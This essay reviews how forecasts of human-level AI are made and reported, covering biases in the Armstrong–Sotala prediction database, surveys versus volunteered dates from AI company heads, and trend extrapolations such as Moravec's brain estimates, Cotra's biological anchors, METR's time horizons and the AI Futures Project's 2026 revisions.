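Forecasters seem to place AI roughly the same number of years away whenever they make their predictions. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years until AI was 0.13, whereas it would have been negative if forecasters had favored the same calendar year. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, and their dates are spread over decades, so the two patterns would look almost the same. According to Coefficient Giving, when Katja Grace of AI Impacts put individual predictions and surveys on one chart, the dates clustered around 2040–2050, which could just as easily suggest that people prefer a particular calendar year.

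Predictions that place AI a fixed number of years away are not necessarily biased. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found weak evidence of a tendency to predict that AI is around 20 years away, and little evidence that bias was the cause.

### The column that didn't record experts

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that experts and non-experts predicted practically the same dates, which suggested that expertise did not help. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated this finding two years later. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation of the predictions was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

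The result came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at a date, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority". This apparently meant that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. That entry appeared for 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

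Their "non-experts" therefore included AI researchers who had given an argument or a model. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist, counted as an expert. Five people, including Brooks and Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had explained their dates on some occasions but not others. The comparison therefore can't show whether experts and laypeople predict alike.

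Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages match groups of 13, 15, 22 and 8 predictions, so the 13% is one prediction out of eight. The range is also wider than before, which makes the shares hard to compare with the earlier 34% and 39%.

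Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favored 10 to 25 years. That seems generous to the theory for the AI researchers, since it depends on about six predictions, and nearly as many put AI more than 75 years away. The clustering is much clearer among AGI researchers and futurists, about half of whose dates fall in the range. So the remaining cluster is among people who were already enthusiastic about AGI, many of whom knew one another. According to a comment in the online discussion *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, predictors very rarely cite each other, but people who have argued on the same mailing lists for years could have influenced each other without citations.

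### Famous dates

The best-known individual predictions fit the 15-to-25-year pattern only some of the time:

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | A machine passes the Turing test 30% of the time | 2000 | 50 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | 20 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | A machine sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
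| I. J. Good | 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | 12–37 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | 30 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | 40 |

The best example of a receding date is the forecast by Good, a mathematician who had worked on codebreaking. Over eight years, he postponed his predicted date by sixteen years, to 1994. But Good was born in 1916 and would have been 77 or 78 in 1994. The later date therefore fits the Maes–Garreau law equally well, and single cases are easy to find for either theory.

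Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the idea of the singularity in an essay reprinted as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Armstrong's midpoint rule converts this range to a single date, 2017, although Vinge never singled out that year. That is 24 years after the prediction, which puts it inside the cluster.

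Kurzweil predicts fixed calendar years, based mainly on trends in computing power, so his 2029 date was thirty years away in 1999 and is now three years away. He has been less consistent about what will happen by then. He says he has consistently predicted that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029, but according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) he has also repeatedly said that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do", which is a far bigger claim. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will turn 81 in 2029, so the field's most famous forecaster fits the Maes–Garreau law almost perfectly, which may be one reason so many people believe the law.

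Some early predictions have also become more extreme in the retelling. Muehlhauser found that Simon followed his sentence about "any work that a man can do" by saying that people would keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The article, which also gave Turing's first name as "Ronald", was by Darrach, the journalist whom the database treated as an expert.

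### Fifteen failures

By 2012, the dates given in 15 of the database's predictions had passed without human-level AI. Most of the 15 were made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when enthusiasm and funding collapsed. Armstrong and Sotala plotted the number of years between when each prediction was made and the date it gave, and found an "uncanny similarity" between the 15 and the rest. They concluded that newer predictions might well suffer from the same errors.

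AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose three people make predictions in each of 1985, 1995 and 2005, and each time one says ten years, one says twenty and one says thirty. By 2012, the ten- and twenty-year predictions from 1985 and the ten-year prediction from 1995 have failed. So if people's habits don't change, failed predictions should tend to be shorter than predictions in the full set. If the two groups look the same, newer predictions must include fewer long ones than older predictions did.

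Comparing earlier and later predictions directly is better, though imperfect. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead, with differences small enough to be chance. But all six predictions from before 1980 gave dates less than 30 years away, the overall median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only (1/2)⁶ = 1.6% of the time. So the earliest published predictions were probably more optimistic than later ones.

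These predictions don't show what early researchers in general expected. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early publications in the field don't indicate how quickly their authors expected progress. Many sceptics declared AI impossible, which gave the collectors no date to record. Nobody in the database named a date more than fifty years away until the 1990s. After the early excitement, predictions became rare, and the collectors found only three published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

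### Volunteering a date

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that people who publish a date without being asked tend to say things they think others don't already believe, which favors both very early and very late dates. Someone who expects AI in ten years is also likely to worry about it more, and therefore write about it more, than someone who expects it in a hundred. Publishers presumably prefer earlier dates too.

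Even the topic of a book can bias a collection. If ten authors each write about life in 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The others have no reason to, so a collector will find only early dates.

Collectors can make this worse by recording only some of the answers. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The original database recorded Kurzweil's prediction that one would, but omitted Kapor's prediction that none would. Another group had apparently chosen between AI within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors entered only the first answer, so the database gained several predictions of "70 years", a number taken from the question.

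Surveys suffer less from these problems because answering takes little effort, is usually anonymous and requires no surprising opinion. But if people join a field because they are optimistic about it, surveys and public statements share that bias. In public statements made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that much of this gap comes from who chooses to work on AGI, but notes that AGI researchers might know more.

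To see how much volunteering matters, AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three surveys had medians 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one had a median two years earlier, and three fell within a wide range of comparable statements. AI Impacts puts the difference at around a decade, and the comparison can't support a more precise figure. Kruel's interviews were counted on both sides, as a survey and as part of the database. The true gap could also be larger, because someone who expects AI in 2020 but is discussing 2060 may write only that it will exist by 2060, and the database would record 2060.

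The 1972 poll of computer scientists gives a starker contrast. Armstrong posted Sotala's figures for it in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*. Of 63 people, 46 expected adult-level AI to take fifty years or more. (Müller and Bostrom's percentages for this poll, which add up to 62, look very much like head counts.) Sotala thought the poll gave some support to the idea that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than those who publish predictions. AI Impacts objected that most of the published predictions were decades newer than the poll. Comparing the poll only with predictions from before 1980 would make the difference larger, but there are just six of those.

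The same contrast appears among more recent forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* collects several that heads of AI companies volunteered in 2025. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said it was maybe five to ten years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts don't volunteer their forecasts but are asked for them every month. In spring 2026 their median was 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century.

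Working in the industry doesn't seem to explain the gap. In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry gave very similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for leading AI companies, so a difference between people at those companies and everyone else could have gone undetected.

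The company heads may give early dates to attract money and staff, or because people who expect AGI soon are the ones who start AGI companies. Neither reason makes the dates wrong. Todd found that AI experts also underestimated recent progress, so the panel's date may be wrong, and the gap between it and the company heads' dates may not measure their error.

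## Why many dates come without reasons

Many published dates for human-level AI come without reasons that readers can check. In the 2012 database, 62 of the 95 dated predictions (65%) had the label "expert authority", which Grace explained mostly meant that the date came with no further argument.

People in a more recent survey explained themselves even less. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict how AI would develop during 2025, and the research group Epoch AI analysed the answers. Only 33 people (8%) explained their forecast of AI companies' revenue, and 22 of those explanations were vague. Some respondents claimed to have extrapolated past trends without saying which ones. A forecast of revenue a year ahead should be much easier to explain than a date for superhuman machines, especially as the survey supplied a recent revenue figure to start from.

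A forecaster who gives no reasons may still have some. Kurzweil, for example, sometimes mentions trends in computer hardware and sometimes doesn't, but his date hardly changes. A reader who sees only the date can't tell whether it came from a calculation or a guess.

### Why forecasters leave reasons out

Surveys mostly ask for numbers. Adamczewski notes that respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers typed figures into text fields and never saw the curves that the organizers later fitted to those figures. The headline date, 2047, came from averaging the curves, so there is no argument for that year in particular. Adamczewski admits that the phrase "the median expert thinks" has a similar problem, since nobody in the survey answered a question about 2048 or 2103, the years in Adamczewski's own summary.

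Explaining a forecast also takes time. Murphy and colleagues point out that the Pew Research Center aims for ten to fifteen minutes per survey on its American opinion panel. LEAP's surveys each have five or six questions and ask for written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Some forecasters have no argument to give. Armstrong and Sotala found predictions that were openly based on the predictor's feelings, including one by I. J. Good from 1962 and one by Armstrong from 2007. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found explanations such as "this was a naive guess". Other forecasters may have real insight that they can't fully put into words, but readers can't tell it from a guess when a form collects only a number.

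Forecasters also have little to lose by being wrong. Someone who names a year two decades away can get credit now and retire before the date arrives. Earlier surveys of AI researchers paid people the same amount however accurate they were. LEAP gives prizes for accuracy, which should make people more careful about questions that will soon have an answer, but someone who expects AGI in 2050 can't win a prize for that date any time soon.

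Even a forecaster who invites scrutiny can avoid it on AGI. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions every year, and Lee reports that of last year's ten, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. Under the report's rules, a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. That rule can't be used to grade "AGI 2027", which has no conditions.

### How 2047 became 2026

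Dates lose more information as other people repeat them. The 2023 survey produced two dates, 2047 for tasks (HLMI) and 2116 for occupations (FAOL). Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the one for tasks and one gave both. Seven articles is a tiny sample, but the pattern fits what happened in the press.

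One example is PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, a news story from October 2025. Its text explains that 2047 is the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and also mentions 2116. The researchers had given no reason for the gap between the two dates, so the story supplied its own, attributing the later date to "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". That can't be right, because both survey questions asked people to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

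The figure changed much more on its way through a consultancy called AIMultiple. Dilmegani (2025), in *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, claimed to have analysed 8,590 predictions. The total consists of 5,288 people in surveys, 3,290 participants on Metaculus and 12 well-known individuals. It is less impressive than it sounds:

- The Metaculus figure adds up the participants in four separate questions, so anyone who answered all four counts four times. One of those questions was about passing a Turing test and another about "weakly general" AI, which are both easier than HLMI.
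- Dilmegani credits Müller and Bostrom's poll with 550 participants. That is about how many people they contacted, and only 170 replied.
- One of the surveys on the page didn't ask for a date at all.

Dilmegani wrote that researchers in the 2023 survey expected HLMI to occur "until 2040". The survey's actual result was a 50% chance by 2047, so Dilmegani left out the probability and gave a date seven years too early. Dilmegani doesn't explain the date, but it may come from the half of respondents who answered fixed-probabilities questions, whose pooled date was 2040.

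Live Science covered an earlier version of the same analysis, from February 2025. It wrote that the 2,778 researchers suggested AGI would arrive "by 2040 at the latest", but their pooled forecast gave HLMI less than a 50% chance by then. It also reported a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2040 and 2061. Those years were the range of medians from different surveys, and each survey left a 50% chance of arrival after its own median.

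The headline then gave an even earlier year, 2026. That date came from company heads among the 12 individuals, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The thousands of other people in the count made the story sound authoritative, but the date did not come from them.

Writers can also change the event being predicted. In an article for *Discover* magazine, the journalist Avery Hurt cited the 2016 survey of AI researchers as evidence that many give at least even odds that some people alive today will see an "AI singularity". Replacing the year with a lifetime is reasonable, since a baby born in 2016 would be 45 in 2061, the survey's median year. But that year was for HLMI, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people need not cause the irreversible change that Hurt describes.

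Forecasters who explain themselves at length have the same trouble. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with supporting research. More than seven months later, they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had only been their most likely year. Many readers were bound to miss this because the year was in the title.

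Careful reports omit fewer details, but they usually still omit some. The Forecasting Research Institute published its 2050 date for AGI with a definition, an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and the 25% and 75% years. But its subheading gives a median of 2050 without mentioning that this assumes AGI arrives by 2100. Lee, who criticizes others for omitting definitions, repeats the institute's definition but also leaves that assumption out of his summary.

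### When an unexplained judgement is good

An unexplained judgement can still be reliable. A chess master may be unable to say why a move feels right, but has played thousands of games and learned within hours whether such moves worked. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research by the psychologist James Shanteau (1992) and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) into when experts judge well. Kahneman and Klein emphasize that the situation must contain regular patterns and that the expert must have had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback.

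The left column below lists all of Armstrong and Sotala's favorable conditions, and the right column shows how they apply to AI dates as of 2026.

| Experts judge better when | Dates for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| What they are judging stays the same | AI methods keep changing |
| They are judging things, not behavior | Both matter, since investors and governments affect the date |
| They agree on what they are looking at | Definitions differ |
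| The problem is fairly predictable | Some trends are, but new ideas are not |
| People expect some errors | Yes |
| The task repeats | Each kind of machine first arrives only once |
| They get feedback | None yet on the arrival date |
| Objective analysis is available | Only for parts of the problem |
| They can break the problem into parts | Yes, but many don't |
| Decision aids are common | More so than in 2012 |

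In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala thought that AI dates clearly met only one condition, the tolerance of errors. That verdict now looks a little harsh, because forecasters have better data and more models. It still holds for feedback, which they consider one of the most important factors. A researcher with thirty years in AI has had a lot of practice building systems, but the only feedback on predicted arrival dates has come when early ones passed without the machine arriving.

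Disagreement among experts is another reason to doubt their dates. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if experts with similar training give dates fifty years apart, the dates can't come from that training. This conclusion is too strong, since experts might share some useful knowledge and disagree about the rest. But a reader who has only the dates can't tell which expert to believe.

Forecasters can improve by practising on related questions that resolve sooner. LEAP asks its panelists such questions and shows them how accurate their earlier forecasts were. It isn't clear how much this practice helps them predict arrival dates. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as people who expected it later, so the results gave neither group much reason to change its mind.

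### Steady work or a missing idea

A bare date also hides what kind of event the forecaster has in mind. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight. It is much harder to predict when somebody will have an idea than to predict grind, which people do fairly well. Managers, for example, can often estimate how long a project will take, at least if they aren't working on it themselves, and video games tend to come out late but not extremely late.

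For example, suppose human-level AI depends on a single idea that is 20 years away on average and, until it is found, is equally likely to turn up at any time. The chance that it is still missing after *t* years is then e^(−*t*/20), so it has a 10% chance of arriving within about 2 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 46.

Now suppose that AI instead requires twenty smaller steps, one after another. Each takes a year on average and is just as unpredictable, for its size, as the single idea. The average wait is still 20 years, but quick steps and slow steps partly cancel out. The middle 80% of outcomes now runs from about 14½ to 26 years, instead of from 2 to 46. (This assumes that delays are independent. A war or a collapse in funding could hold up every step at once.)

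Two forecasters could therefore both say "twenty years" and mean very different things. Armstrong and Sotala complain about predictions that AI will arrive once computers match some measure of the brain's power. Such predictions treat AI as pure grind and often skip the crucial step of showing that no new idea is needed. Many researchers have thought one is needed. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Dilmegani summarizes, 76% of 475 respondents said scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. Any date they gave would presumably include a guess about when someone will find a better approach.

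In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as their example of an insight that nobody could date. They suggested that a solution probably wasn't close because the problem had stayed open for so long. In 2025 LEAP asked experts for a similar forecast, the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%, so they had no shared way of estimating it. The high median may also mean that many of them expected insight to become more like grind, at least in mathematics, once companies could set large numbers of AI systems to look for ideas.

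### Asking for reasons

LEAP shows that most experts can explain their forecasts if someone asks and pays them. In its first three waves, participants wrote 1.7 million words of explanation, including over 460,000 from experts. The experts' explanations averaged 92 words, and a quarter exceeded 100 words, compared with 47% of those by superforecasters. Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and human and AI judges award prizes for the best explanations. This suggests that the lack of reasons elsewhere has a lot to do with how surveys ask, although people who dislike explaining themselves may have turned LEAP down.

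Experts who write down their reasons still disagree. Where LEAP let people express their uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. A written reason also may not be what produced the forecast, because people can choose a number first and justify it afterwards, particularly if there is a prize for a good justification.

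Explanations are more clearly useful for finding mistakes. One AI Digest question was about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems on which the highest possible average score was about 1.82. Some people forecast higher scores, and their explanations led Epoch AI to suspect they had never considered the limit. On a coding test, some people started from an old record of 55% when the latest was about 72%, probably because the organizers updated the figures only after the survey began. Without explanations, these forecasts would have looked merely optimistic or pessimistic.

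A forecast can be wrong even when the arguments for it are good. On that coding test, people gave several reasons to expect fast progress, such as companies working specifically to improve their scores. Epoch AI thought the arguments were broadly right, but the median forecast was too high.

We have little evidence on whether giving reasons changes the date people predict. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts was mislabelled. It was a rough comparison of predictions without stated reasons and predictions with them, and Grace notes that the two sets look much alike. But the categories were too muddled to show whether giving reasons makes a difference. LEAP can't show this either, because it asks everyone for reasons. A survey could test it by asking a random half of its respondents to explain their thinking before they give a date. AI Impacts could easily add this,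 since it already assigns question wordings at random.

Stated reasons make a date easier to revise. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained why Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They measure progress by how long a human would need for the coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought that this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder would need to handle one-year tasks instead of three-year tasks. If the doubling time stays at 4 months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months. Someone who accepts the faster doubling but still thinks three-year tasks are required can work out a later date.

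Readers can also see where the argument is weak. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". One is that nobody knows what length of task an automated coder must be able to complete, or whether any finite length would be enough.

Reasons also let people check part of a forecast before its date arrives, which they can't do with a date alone. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 because four sources of progress, including larger training runs and AI agents, would keep working through 2028. He also estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. When he looked back in October 2026, all four sources were still working, but his estimates had been too low.

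## Dates derived from trends and models

Forecasters who do show their reasoning often turn out to be doing the same short calculation. They pick a measure of progress that has been doubling at a steady rate, decide what level of it would mean human-level AI, and work out when the trend will get there:

arrival date = today + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current level)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the target and the current level gives the number of doublings left. If the target is eight times the current level, three doublings are left, which take six years at two years each. The hard part is choosing the target, because nobody has built the machine, so nobody knows what level it needs.

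### Matching the brain

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec measured progress by computing power and based his target on the human brain. He started with the retina because engineers had written programs that did similar work, such as finding edges in an image. A computer would need to run about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's job. The brain is very roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina's processing tissue, so Moravec set the target at 100 trillion instructions per second.

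A fast personal computer of the time reached about a billion, which left about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each. Moravec expected cheap machines to have enough power in the 2020s.

Kurzweil's dates come from the same kind of curve. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil put the brain at about 10 quadrillion calculations per second, expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020, and allowed until 2029 for the software. Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 by extending the curve to the point where the computing power added in a year would be a billion times that of all human brains. The choice of a billion doesn't follow from the trend, and a target of a million would have given an earlier date.

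The hardware arrived roughly when predicted. A single AI chip now exceeds Moravec's figure, but high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) didn't arrive with it, because a fast computer also has to be trained.

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) dealt with part of this problem by estimating how much computing it would take to *train* transformative AI. Cotra considered six targets. The lowest was the computing that a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹. Cotra then estimated how much computing the largest training run could use each year, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, and weighted the targets by how plausible they seemed. The median date was around 2050.

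The highest and lowest targets are 17 powers of ten apart, or 56 doublings. If affordable computing doubled once a year, switching from one to the other would move the date by 56 years, so the date depended heavily on the weights given to the targets. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040, and now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and measures progress quite differently.

### Hours of human work

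METR's measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve, which one can write as

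P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% gives a horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/*b*). If *b* is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% one.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to a project, who are much slower than people who know it well. METR also expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously.

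METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend carried over to real work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period, but about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023.

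The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and it gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

The best 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours in April 2026. A working month is 167 hours, so an AI that could do month-long tasks at the same success rate is log₂(167 ÷ 1.5) = 6.8 doublings away. That would take 27 months if each doubling takes four months and 48 if it takes seven. A working year of 2,000 hours is 10.4 doublings away, which would take 42 months at the faster rate or 73 at the slower.

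| Starting level | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours at 80%, April 2026 | 4 months | July 2028 | October 2029 |
| 1.5 hours at 80%, April 2026 | 7 months | April 2030 | May 2032 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |

The November figures bring both dates forward by a year or more, but mainly because the 40 hours presumably refers to a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months after April, it had reached only about six hours by November and would not reach month-long tasks until spring 2028. A date quoted from this trend without its success rate is therefore ambiguous by most of a year.

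Even people who work with these numbers daily can make forecasts that soon look outdated. In January 2026 the best measured 50% horizon was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Cotra had extended the trend to the end of the year and rounded up a little, which gave a median of 24 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. That measurement was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could complete nearly every task in the test.

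### Which mistakes matter

If the starting level is wrong by a factor of *k*, the date moves by only log₂ *k* doubling times, but an error in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling.

The doubling time held up when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. It changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or five months at the faster rate. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The true doubling time could still be different if METR gave its harder tasks to better people, a possible bias that remains untested.

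The formula treats every doubling as equally hard, but a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) contradicts this. Tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AIs as tasks taking thirty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. Some of the fast growth of recent years may therefore have come from crossing an easy stretch. The stretch that matters for these forecasts, from a week to a year, has the worst data. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) noted that none of its roughly 230 tasks took longer than 30 hours, and rated the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than anything in the statistics. The newest version has longer tasks, but the human times are mostly estimates.

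The doubling time may also change. The usual reason to expect it to shorten, given by Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should need little more to keep going for several months. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a working year after 27 months instead of 42, and becomes infinite after 40. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches a working year after 68 months. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing this one assumption can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is very little data to show which assumption is right.

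*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when companies would already be spending much of their computing budget on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and could no longer increase that spending so quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

Forecasters also disagree about how long a task an AI would have to complete. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* allows a couple of years between month-long tasks and AGI, so it arrives at 2029 even with a doubling time of three to four months. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that AIs would match people sooner, in about 2026 or 2027, because it compares them with the human success rate at each task length, and people often fail at long tasks too. METR has played down those human success rates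 because the people it hired had little incentive to finish the long tasks. That seems a serious problem for the comparison, since people who give up because the pay is poor make the AI look better than it is.

In the strongest attack on the whole approach, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal, the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. The extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

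A factor of 33 is only five doublings. Starting from 16 minutes in autumn 2026, month-long tasks are 9.3 doublings away, so at four months per doubling they would arrive in late 2029. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply, which is more damaging to early dates. If real work has its own, much longer doubling time, the dates could slip by decades, but four months of data from one company isn't enough to establish that. Naam discusses the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

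METR's newest results suggest why the two kinds of measurement diverge. METR asked models to design AI evaluations it could use in its own research, a task that cannot be checked automatically. According to Faisal, none of the designs was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

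The AI Futures Project's model starts from the formula and adds feedback. The original version used time horizons to estimate how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need, then simulated how that coder would speed up further research. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's trend flawed but the best single piece of evidence about coding automation. By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from the uplift, so that no benefit counts as zero, and estimate when the result will reach the level of an automated coder. They also tried extrapolating revenue. Replacing time horizons with these measures partly answers the critics of time horizons, but the method still requires a target that nobody has observed.

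In November the group's dates jumped, mostly because of one study. METR had spent eleven weeks looking into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), gives the main figures. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many benchmarks, and since October 2025 they had gained about 29. METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that by October 2026 around 80% of the extra speed was due to AI. That makes the part due to AI

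1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the old pace.

The group's model had not expected this. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when AI could replace a company's human researchers:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
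| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up in software work per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

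The last date gets later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. The group bases its 2027 date and its 35–65% chance of AI that beats experts before 2028 largely on these estimates and on METR's study.

There are good reasons to be wary of such a large change. METR made clear that the 80% is a guess. The 1.9 depends on how one estimates benchmark difficulty, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. At 1.1, AI would contribute a speed-up of only 8%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions cover the reasons for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so outsiders can't check that step.

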